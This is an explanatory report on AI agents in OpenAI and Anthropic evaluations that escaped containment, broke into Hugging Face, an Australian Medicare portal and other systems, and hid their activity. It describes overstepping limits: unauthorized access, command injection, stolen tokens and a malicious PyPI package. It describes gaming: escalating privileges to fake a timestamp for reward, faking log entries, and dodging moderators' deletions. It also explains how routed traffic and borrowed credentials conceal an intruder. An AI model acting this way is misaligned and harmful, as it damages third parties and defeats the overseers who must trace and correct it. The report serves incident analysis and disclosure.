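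Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI has not said what the team did about it.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many entry points on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI's responders do not seem to have discovered this until July.

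Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an Artifactory outage. Responders investigated the next day and found a user account that agents had created for themselves, along with plugins that let them run commands on the server. They took Artifactory offline, saved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which also cleared the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

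OpenAI's tools had worked on both occasions. The responders in June had described the message board correctly, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about it or see why it mattered. They treated the episode as a software vulnerability and fixed it. If a human intruder had gained administrator access, the obvious next question would have been what else that person had broken into.

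OpenAI's timeline shows no further alert until 12:03 UTC on 19 July, almost eight days after an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The tool had detected unusual use of Artifactory accounts inside OpenAI, but nothing involving Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone that weekend, the company might have taken even longer to notice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

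OpenAI had AI monitors that might have caught the agents earlier, but it had not switched them on for the evaluations in question. They were already checking the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of OpenAI's internal coding work. OpenAI estimated that the version it was running in late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had by then tuned the monitors to recognise the behaviour in this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well they would detect unfamiliar behaviour. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

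OpenAI described its failure differently in two accounts on the same day, writing in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in the plain-language account that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* states more bluntly that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Failure to act is the fairer description of 27 June, when staff understood a good part of what the agents were doing and let them carry on.

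### Why a borrowed credential hides its user

A server records when a request arrived, which network address it came from, what was requested and which account the credential belongs to, but these records don't show who sent the request. If an agent uses a token that a researcher left in a public file, the log shows the researcher's account. The agents had 14 such tokens for Hugging Face, so their first uploads would have looked like 14 users publishing datasets.

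An investigator would normally check the network address next, since a login from an unusual location can indicate an intruder. But the agents sent much of their traffic through other people's machines, including the Modal customer's container and the screenshot service. After they connected the container to Hugging Face's private network, some of their requests appeared to come from one of the company's own machines.

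The agents disguised their orders to the captured servers in a similar way. An agent installed a script on the servers that checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there. Anyone watching for suspicious outside connections would have seen Hugging Face's servers connecting to Hugging Face. On 13 July an agent also used a stolen key to propose a change to the company's private code, and according to METR it gave the change a harmless-sounding description.

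Hugging Face worked out that it was dealing with AI, but the commands in a log do not include the name of the model that wrote them. Its disclosure described many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and Hugging Face guessed that the attacker had built on a framework for security research.

OpenAI had a similar problem on its own network. Until early July, many of its research workloads shared an Artifactory credential, so a record of the credential used for a request could not show which agent had made the request.

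### How the two investigations met

OpenAI found the connection while following up the alert of 19 July, not while looking for Hugging Face's attacker. Staff discovered that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run had stolen Artifactory's signing key, a secret that the software uses to authenticate access tokens, and had sent the key to an outside site. The agents had used a file stored at Organization 1 in this attack. That file led staff to the agents' storage account there, which also held the Hugging Face credentials.

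According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one when Hugging Face replied on 20 July that it had already replaced credentials from this haul.

The reply suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident but did not prove it, because stolen credentials get passed around and two unrelated thieves can end up with the same one. OpenAI said only that the match made this "possible". The server name and the storage account that had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation were stronger evidence. An unrelated thief would have had little reason to involve an internal OpenAI server, and two thieves would be unlikely to store their files in the same stranger's account.

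The match needed records from both companies. Hugging Face had noticed the intruders, kept evidence and could say within hours which credentials it had lost. An organisation that never noticed an intrusion would have no such evidence to compare with OpenAI's records. OpenAI would have to find the intrusion in its own records and then persuade the organisation to search its old logs, if it still had any.

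Outsiders without a developer's records have to rely on weaker evidence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. Some of the agents had chosen names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Both clues pointed towards OpenAI, but Azure has many customers and anyone can pick a user name. OpenAI's acknowledgement that the agents were its own was much stronger evidence.

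### Why tracing takes months

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the attacker's log and says it reconstructed the break-in in hours, rather than the usual days. Schneier on Security quotes its explanation that the log came from a code sandbox the attacker had used, which meant that much of the evidence was in one place.

OpenAI needed to know what its models had done on any outside system, while Hugging Face wanted to know only about its own. Any run in which agents had found a way online might include a visit to another site, so OpenAI's investigators went back over millions of rollouts, each a record of a model's single attempt at a task.

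METR's review shows how much work it takes to read the transcripts. It covered mainly one week of one evaluation, with roughly 1,300 transcripts that were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even at an average of one million tokens each, they would total about a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 30 years to read them. AI agents did most of the reading, and the review still used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits.

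One of those agents overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a search for victims, similar mistakes could leave out affected organisations or include unaffected ones.

Tracing a known attack is also easier than finding an unknown one. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts for the reviewers by searching for signs of the Hugging Face intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face and Modal. Investigators cannot search by name for a website that they do not know the agents visited. They can instead list every outside address in the records, but then they have to establish whether each request got through and, if so, whether the agent read a public page or got into an account without permission. The part of Artifactory that held the main message board contained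 about 20 million files and folders, and a large share of them came from agents trying to reach web addresses or to move data through the server.

The records are also incomplete. METR estimated that its transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board that week. Many lacked small pieces, often because a container had reset. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked at least one entry to show a different command from the one they had run. METR considered all the fakes it found to be small, obvious experiments, and saw no case of agents using the technique to hide an intrusion. However, it could not rule out that they had altered some logs afterwards.

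On 12 July agents stole dozens of keys for third-party services from Hugging Face's servers. Each key might have let them into another company's systems, so the search extends to those companies too. The service that issued a key usually has the best record of whether anyone used it.

The review had barely started when Altman spoke on 29 July. OpenAI had connected its agents to Hugging Face nine days earlier. Its July 28 update said it had "been finding" the cases of account-level access, so it was still discovering new ones. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another version of a model from the same family as the research prototype, and METR's team arrived that evening. In late September Altman still called the review "extensive and ongoing", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). By early October it covered roughly 50 petabytes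 of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026), and Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations.

A search on this scale would have been slow for anyone, but OpenAI made it slower by not tracing the agents' activity in late May or June, when it would have had far fewer runs to review. It also had not given each agent separate credentials, which would have made the agents easier to tell apart.

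### Estimating what nobody has found

Even a finished review would not show how many sites it had missed. Statisticians can sometimes estimate that number by comparing two incomplete searches, a method called capture–recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Take some invented numbers. A developer's list has 100 affected sites, a list by outside researchers has 20, and 10 sites are on both. The developer therefore found half of the sites that the outsiders found. If it also found half of all the affected sites, its 100 are half of the total, and the total is 200:

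100 × 20 / 10 = 200

The two lists together name 110 different sites, so the estimate implies that another 90 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that a site on one list is no more or less likely than any other site to be on the second. It also assumes that both lists cover the same kind of site over the same period, that every entry is genuine, and that whoever compares the lists can recognise the same site on both. Even if all this holds, an overlap of 10 is a small number to rely on. If chance had made it 7, the estimate would have been about 286, and if 13, about 154.

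Both lists would probably favour conspicuous cases, because the developer and outsiders would each find an agent that leaves thousands of posts on a website more easily than one that quietly reads a single account. The lists would then overlap more than independent lists would, which would make the estimate too low.

The error can be large. Suppose there are 500 affected sites, of which 100 are conspicuous and 400 obscure. The developer finds 80 of the conspicuous sites and 20 of the obscure ones, while the outsiders find 12 conspicuous sites and 8 obscure ones. On average, the developer's list will include 80% of the outsiders' 12 and 5% of their 8, so the two lists will share 10 sites. The formula again gives 200, although the true number is 500.

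Copying between the lists also makes the estimate too low, for instance when the developer adds a site after reading about it in the news. The estimate is too high if the two searches look in different places, or if outsiders blame the developer for someone else's bots.

Nobody can do this calculation for OpenAI's agents from public data, because the overlap is unknown. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI published summaries of its cases with the names removed. OpenAI was still notifying organisations, starting with those whose security its models might have bypassed or whose services they had disrupted or harmed. Its list was therefore still growing and leaned towards serious cases. Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI did not directly address how many sites agents had used to leave each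 other messages.

Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security counted 55 websites from which OpenAI's agents had taken data. Most of the data was public, so many of those sites might not belong on a list of break-ins. Even if the two lists covered the same kind of case, their lengths alone would be of little use for estimating the total, because the estimate also depends on how many sites appear on both. If one list had 100 sites and the other had 55, an overlap of 50 would give an estimate of 110 sites, and an overlap of 5 would give 1,100.

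## What was found after the remark

When Altman spoke on 29 July, the public knew of accounts on four outside services that OpenAI's agents had used in the Hugging Face attack, and of a few more from other evaluations. Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters source who named Modal as one of the four services. If the source was right, OpenAI had counted the Modal customer's application as an account, and there was no fifth service. Two months after the remark, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity.

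The figures of four and 100 measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a rise in victims. The four were services on which agents had used someone's account. The 100 include organisations from which an agent may only have read a file that was already public. Journalists and researchers published several other numbers in between, and those measure different things again.

### The Reuters report of 31 July

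Two days after the remark, Reuters reported that more of OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, and that investigators had found notes that could guide later versions. These agents reportedly stayed inside OpenAI's own network, so the story did not support the IBTimes UK headline about more hacked companies, which appeared the same day.

OpenAI said that the Reuters story contained inaccuracies but did not specify which details it disputed, according to *OpenAI Breach Probe Widens*, an unsigned summary and a weak source. The objection is hard to weigh because it could concern anything from a wrong date to the whole story. The summary also cites Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who cautioned that nobody had yet established what the notes were for.

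Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirmed much of the general picture. Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May, although these may not be the notes that Reuters meant. The story now looks less reassuring, because other agents had been reaching outside websites since late May, even if the escapes Reuters described ended at the edge of OpenAI's network.

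### The German wiki

The next large find came from outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, who published a report on 4 September about DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been posting. According to SiliconANGLE, people had edited the site about 20 times in the previous decade. The agents used it to swap tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

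Moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that one agent responded by posting a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), the agent gave the backup a name beginning with ZZZ because a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. The researchers later rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

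About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Fortune also reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses came to the wiki. Somebody at OpenAI appears to have found the pages and acted before the researchers published. The day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

Published counts of the activity run from about 15,000 to 18,000. Fortune reports more than 15,000 edits by agents, and SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts. These figures are technically consistent, but the difference between edits and posts doesn't explain the gap. A wiki post can be edited several times, so Fortune's count should be the higher one. Counting only the 98.5% of edits that came from Microsoft's cloud doesn't explain it either, since that would still leave about 16,700.

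Journalists most likely used "edits" and "posts" for the same thing and rounded differently. The higher totals may also include edits by people, such as moderators cleaning up. The differences between the totals matter little to the question about hacking, because none of these edits required a break-in. Anyone may edit DSEwiki, as with Wikipedia, so this counts as unwanted use of an open service.

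The agents kept contributing even though moderators deleted page after page, which plainly showed that their contributions were being refused. But the deletions did not lock the agents out. Their conduct would be harder to defend if the moderators had blocked their accounts and they had found a way around the block.

### A dozen more websites

On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of the agents on 12 more websites. One was a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Agents had edited it nearly 30 times between May and July, leaving links to help each other with tasks. They had also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working together on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa.

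The odder case was at Vanderbilt University, which has a public page of website traffic statistics. Agents requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times, and in doing so wrote their queries for FBI crime data into the university's log, where anyone could read them. One query contained a user's access key, a string of characters that identifies a registered user to a data service.

The agents did not need to break into Vanderbilt's website to do this. Their use of the key is more troubling because, if it belonged to a stranger, they used an exposed credential and exposed it again by writing it into a public log. The damage was probably small, since Fortune quotes a remark that almost anyone could get such a key and that some holders had not guarded theirs well. Still, using the key is the only act in Fortune's account of these sites that might count as a hack even under the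 broad definition, which covers entering an account without permission.

The count of twelve also includes only what outsiders could see. The researchers relied on public traces such as edit histories and open logs, so they were bound to find message boards and miss break-ins.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found the most serious new case by reviewing its own records. On 19 June, an agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November.

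OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia. The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

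OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. Intruders often use a test file to check that they can write to a machine. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

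A person looking for figures on medicines would not normally think of taking over the server. The agent ran without typical production safeguards and behaved much like the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, which also targeted a computer system because it seemed to hold the answer. But this agent's task was ordinary research unrelated to hacking, which suggests that OpenAI could not have limited its search for victims to its hacking evaluations.

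OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, two weeks after Altman's remark, but had not yet told Services Australia when the company published its technical report on 26 August. The public numbers therefore lagged well behind what OpenAI knew. The team emailed the agency on 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the intrusion, using an address for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, and its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

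On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for accessing Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company named Services Australia, the Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales.

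Although four agencies were involved, TechSpot reports that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to the Medicare portal, and that the agents' dealings with the other sites involved public information. OpenAI's apology sounds broader than that. Both accounts can be true if an agent collected public information in a way the site's owner had tried to prevent, for instance by getting around a limit on automated downloads. The agents also attempted more at the Institute of Health and Welfare than they achieved.

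### More than 100 notified organisations

By 16 September, OpenAI had disclosed six further incidents and published a framework for reporting misalignment, which is model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). By 25 September, it had notified "dozens" of third parties, according to Newsroom America.

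Five days later, OpenAI reported a larger number in an update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page to which it adds findings as its review continues. The company had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, though it was still being quoted as saying "dozens" the day before. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* gives the fullest account of the update.

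"Dozens" is vague enough to include 100 organisations, and OpenAI may have written it some time before. The agents had acted months earlier, so even a real rise between two dates would reflect only how quickly staff were sending notices, not new incidents.

OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed its security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its systems. Newsroom America lists a third ground, that misaligned behaviour otherwise harmed a website or service. OpenAI prefers to send a notice in doubtful cases, even when it cannot tell whether the data an agent read was meant to be public. It wrote that a notice "does not mean that any private information was accessed", or that an agent compromised any system.

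Some of the notified organisations are governments and universities. OpenAI says this is because agents doing research tend to look for authoritative public sources, which is plausible, since the Medicare agent was looking for official figures. Some of the agents may have had permission to browse the web and done something there that nobody permitted, without escaping from anything. McKay (2026), in *OpenAI Has Sent Notices of Sketchy AI Behavior to Over 100 Organizations*, quotes OpenAI as saying that in some cases models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied".

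OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records to find these cases. It estimated that one person would need around 66 million years to read that much plain text, which is correct for someone who reads about 240 words a minute without stopping. The company starts with a broad search, then AI systems narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators review what is left. The work uses roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day. METR's whole review of the Hugging Face attack used less computing than OpenAI now pays for in one day of this search.

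This process is weakest in the middle, where the AI systems could discard a real intrusion before any investigator sees it. METR's reviewers had trouble with this kind of mistake in their review of about 1,300 transcripts.

One month into the search, OpenAI had not found another compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. It was working backwards month by month from July, so this result is weak evidence about the early part of the year. There is some reason to expect less hacking in those months, because older models were worse at it and, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents first got online through Artifactory in late May. But that timeline covers only one route out of one sandbox, and agents with permitted internet access did not need that route.

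The review also found that OpenAI's agents had sent training and evaluation data, including images supplied by users, to outside services they were using. By 25 September OpenAI had found 53 instances in which agents posted such images to hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI had got most of the content removed. The hosting sites accept pictures from anyone and were not hacked, so a count of hacked organisations omits this harm to users.

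The main figures published between July and October are as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Quartz, on OpenAI's update | 4 | Accounts, each on a different service, that agents used during the Hugging Face attack |
| 6 September | SiliconANGLE | About 17,000 | Posts by agents on one public wiki |
| 7 September | Fortune | More than 15,000 | Edits by agents on the same wiki |
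| 9 September | Fortune | 12 | Further websites where researchers found traces of agents |
| 16 September | Wheatley | 6 | Further incidents that OpenAI disclosed |
| 25 September | Newsroom America | Dozens | Third parties that OpenAI had notified |
| 25 September | Newsroom America | 53 | Instances of agents posting users' images to hosting sites |
| 28 September | OpenAI | 4 | Australian government bodies whose websites the models accessed |
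| 30 September | Zahn, on OpenAI's update | More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had notified by 26 September |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some cases twice. The four Australian bodies are among the 100 or more, and some of the 12 websites may be too.

### How many of them were hacked

OpenAI sorts its cases into five groups that vary widely in seriousness. The mildest is what it calls agent spam, in which agents post on other people's websites, such as DSEwiki. The owner has to clean up the posts, and the agents may have altered useful information, but they have not entered any restricted system.

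Use of exposed credentials is account-level access, as with the outside accounts in the Hugging Face attack.

Query or command injection means sending a website input that its server runs as an instruction. An intruder can use an injected query to get records that a database should withhold, or an injected command to run programs on the server itself. OpenAI's description of the Medicare case fits command injection, which is a break-in by any ordinary standard when it succeeds.

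The other two groups are harder to classify. Bypassing an access control could mean getting into a confidential database or opening a page that a website hides from automated visitors. Access to runtime internals means reaching the inner workings of a program while it runs, such as its settings. That could expose passwords or nothing sensitive.

*Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to break into a US Department of Education site. If the attempt failed, the department was not hacked, so the attempt belongs in a separate category from successful hacks. Even a failed attempt is a good reason to worry about what the agents will do next, and the department would certainly want to know about it.

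The total of more than 100 is not broken down by group, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many of the organisations lost control of an account or a server. That number is smaller than the number of notices, because at least some of the Australian bodies received one over public information. The one confirmed break-in among four Australian bodies is a poor basis for estimating the overall number, since the Australian cases became public because of the Medicare break-in and are not a random sample.

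Press reports varied in how well they handled this. Reuters wrote of "incidents involving unauthorized activity", which is fair. McKay wrote that the models "may have breached or otherwise negatively impacted" more than 100 organisations, which is also accurate, although a hurried reader will probably remember only "breached". Newsroom America's headline put "Breached Third Parties" next to "Notifies Dozens", which could suggest that dozens of companies were hacked, but its article supports only that dozens were notified.

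The claim that OpenAI's agents hacked dozens of organisations is therefore unproven, though I would not call it false. It would be true under the broad definition if a few dozen of the notices concern exposed credentials, and an agent that can find six exposed Hugging Face tokens in one day has plenty of opportunities. It looks unlikely under the narrow definition, where the intruder must control part of the systems that run a service, because OpenAI would have had to leave a long list of server break-ins out of its public descriptions.

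### What Altman said in October

On 6 October, Constantin reported on an interview Altman gave for the first episode of Politico's podcast Decoded. Politico asked him a better version of the question from July, whether he knew of other cases of OpenAI's models misbehaving that the public had not heard about. He answered that the company was "in the process of disclosing more incidents" and that he knew of nothing else as severe as the cases already public.

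In July Altman had said only that "there could be" undisclosed incidents, and now he confirmed that they existed. It helped that he was asked what he knew, which left him less room to talk about possibilities.

Altman's reassurance was weaker than it sounds, because the public cases already included the Hugging Face intrusion. An incident could be much worse than the Medicare break-in and still be less serious than that intrusion. Altman was also speaking only about what he knew, and most of the 50 petabytes had presumably not been read yet.

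Altman said that some of the cases to come involved security flaws, so OpenAI gives the affected organisations time to fix them and often leaves it to them to go public. This is normal practice in computer security, because announcing an unfixed flaw could help other intruders exploit it. The public list may therefore stay incomplete after the review ends, since an organisation can fix its flaw and keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. McKay also reports that OpenAI will not publicly disclose every incident.

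Altman also argued that OpenAI was reporting things other companies would not. He said many firms would keep quiet about a model that logged in with a password posted on the web, or that exploited a well-known flaw most sites had already fixed. He meant this as evidence of thoroughness, and he may be right about other firms. But both examples are hacks under the broad definition, and the second could also be one under the narrow definition, because exploiting a well-known flaw is still breaking in, even if most other sites have fixed it.

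OpenAI does not appear to have published a higher total or completed the review by early December. The notable additions since October came from the Australian parliament's documents, which gave more detail about a case that was already public.

### How the July remark held up

Under the broad definition, Altman's answer was an understatement when he gave it, because OpenAI had disclosed the accounts a day earlier. Later findings further supported this and showed that the problem was not limited to agents in hacking tests.

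In July, Hugging Face was the only case outside OpenAI publicly known to meet the narrow definition. I think the Medicare portal now meets it too, because the agent ran its own instructions on a server that Services Australia used to provide the service, and wrote a file there. Unlike Modal's customer, which had built an application to run strangers' code, Services Australia had built a page for looking up statistics, so even the agent's first command was an intrusion.

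If a human stranger had done the same thing to the same server, Services Australia would have said that someone had hacked it. Someone could object that "platform-level compromise" ought to mean something more severe, since the agent didn't gain administrator rights, as far as anyone has reported, and it did not stay. OpenAI still calls the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe case it has found, and the two differ greatly in scale.

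The agent had hacked at least one other system almost six weeks before the reporter asked. OpenAI's records contained the evidence on 29 July, but the earliest known sign that its security team had found it dates from 12 August. Altman was right to say "there could be", because OpenAI had not finished looking.

Less evidence supports the IBTimes UK version, that more companies could have been hacked. The new victim was a government agency. By early December, no second company was publicly known to have lost control of its own platform to OpenAI's agents, although most of the notified organisations have not been named publicly.

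## What the episode implies for businesses that use AI

IBTimes UK presented Altman's remark as a warning for companies that build AI into their operations, but the agents did not get into Hugging Face through any AI product that Hugging Face had adopted. Whether the July episode should worry a business that uses AI depends on which of at least four risks the business is concerned about.

### Four exposures

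An AI agent run by another company can attack a business that nobody meant to target, whether or not that business uses AI. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model might have reached the internet. According to McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, Anthropic found that Claude had compromised real systems at three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude attacked one firm because the firm had the same name as a fictional target. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test connected to the internet.

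A business's own agent can exceed its instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude doing this to other people's websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real site when it should not have. It also worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. Such cases are awkward for a business because the harm falls on outsiders. An agent that gets round a fee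 to finish a market report for a business wrongs someone else on that business's behalf.

An attacker can also take over a company's AI tool, as happened at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which lost about $6.34 billion on 29 October. According to the exchange's preliminary account, summarised in Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), an engineer downloaded a malicious coding test during a fake recruitment process, and the attackers moved across developers' devices until they reached a service that authorises wallet transactions. Binance said the attackers had used an internal AI tool, as Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says the tool helped the attackers reach two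 more engineers' computers on 20 October.

Segal said the new thing "is not that the attacker had AI" but that the victim did. The attackers otherwise relied on familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and reused credentials, none of which, he said, required a model. The day before Binance published its account, a Korean lawyer, Lee Kwang-wook (이광욱, 2026), wrote in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* that the thieves had probably used AI hacking tools, since they had got into one of the best-defended exchanges in the world. The methods Segal lists make that inference look weak. Makhana Mornings also notes that Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft. The attackers might have reached those two computers some other way, so the case shows that a company's AI tool can be part of the route, but not that the theft depended on it.

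Finally, intruders can breach a supplier the business depends on. OpenAI was in this position for a few days in July, when it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer before learning that its own agents were responsible. By then, an agent had proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code. OpenAI says the change never reached a release or the live service. If it had, Hugging Face could have passed an intruder's code on to customers who trusted the company.

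A supplier can pass on an attack even when its own systems aren't breached. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which programmers install Python software. SecurityWeek reports that 15 third parties installed it. One was a security company that routinely installed new packages to scan them for malware. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the company's scanner ran Claude's code, which collected the company's credentials and sent them to a destination Claude had set up. Claude then used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but only after this had happened.

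### The argument from July

The case for alarm among businesses that use AI has four premises:

1. Models can carry out long intrusions against live systems.
2. They sometimes do so when nobody has asked them to.
3. Businesses give agents credentials and network access.
4. Production safeguards do not reliably prevent it.

If all four premises hold, a business that uses agents runs a real risk that one of its own agents will break into something. The other risks depend on fewer of these premises, or on different ones.

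| Exposure | Must the business use AI? | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| An outside agent attacks it | No | Premises 1 and 2, for somebody else's model |
| Its own agent exceeds its instructions | Yes | Premises 2, 3 and 4, and premise 1 for a serious break-in |
| An attacker takes over its AI tool | Yes | Premise 3, and safeguards that fail against a person giving hostile orders |
| Intruders breach a supplier | No | None of them, though premise 1 makes it more likely |

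A business could therefore find the argument unconvincing and still have good reason to worry about Binance's problem or about its suppliers.

### Long intrusions

The first premise is the best supported. At Hugging Face, agents kept an intrusion going for days and used previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by one person's attention. Attackers are already benefiting from AI to some extent. Lee cites a case Google published in September, in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

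The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supplied evidence from outside the companies on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The Institute had switched off the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on generally released models and deliberately left internet access on, as it did in all its hacking tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

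That is 21% of the runs. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few runs. If each is treated as an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%. Even 11% is high for actions that affect strangers. However, the figure counts runs in which the model overstepped, so it is weak evidence of how long or how deep an intrusion a model can manage. It supports the second premise better than the first.

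The models' success also depended on weaknesses in their targets. Hugging Face's users had left tokens in public, and the security company's scanner ran untrusted code where it could reach real credentials. McKerchar argues that the events had more to do with poor containment than with a new kind of attacker, and that 30-year-old security practices still decide the outcome. OpenAI, by contrast, describes Hugging Face's systems as hardened. Both can be partly right, since the agents needed new flaws as well as careless users. Many businesses have careless users, so McKerchar's point is reassuring only for those that have followed the old advice.

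### Acting unasked

The evidence for the second premise is more mixed, because in many of the cases somebody had asked the model to attack something.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the three break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed in July and a fourth, from January 2026, that it found later. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same partner. Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the cause was not a model deciding to break out. On this reading, Claude broke into real systems during what it thought was an exercise.

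Mythos 5's false belief that it was in a simulation only partly explains or excuses what it did. According to Virtualization Review, the model considered that it might be on the real internet and stated that publishing the package would then be a real attack. It concluded that it was in a simulation partly because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the identity of the websites it visited, and partly because the date, 2026, looked staged. These were poor reasons to take a risk it had just described. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and the model still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of harm.

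Tasks unrelated to hacking provide better evidence. During training, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with a specific "updated" time, which the site had no way to set. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser ran with root privileges, gave itself the same privileges and changed the time directly. It received a reward for this. In one of the training runs behind the research prototype, OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

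The altered timestamp harmed nobody outside OpenAI, but the situation is common in business. Staff often assign tasks that can't be done as written because a file is missing or a form lacks a field. An employee given such a task would usually say so. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on ExploitGym, and that the longer it let them work, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal had also been given an ordinary research task.

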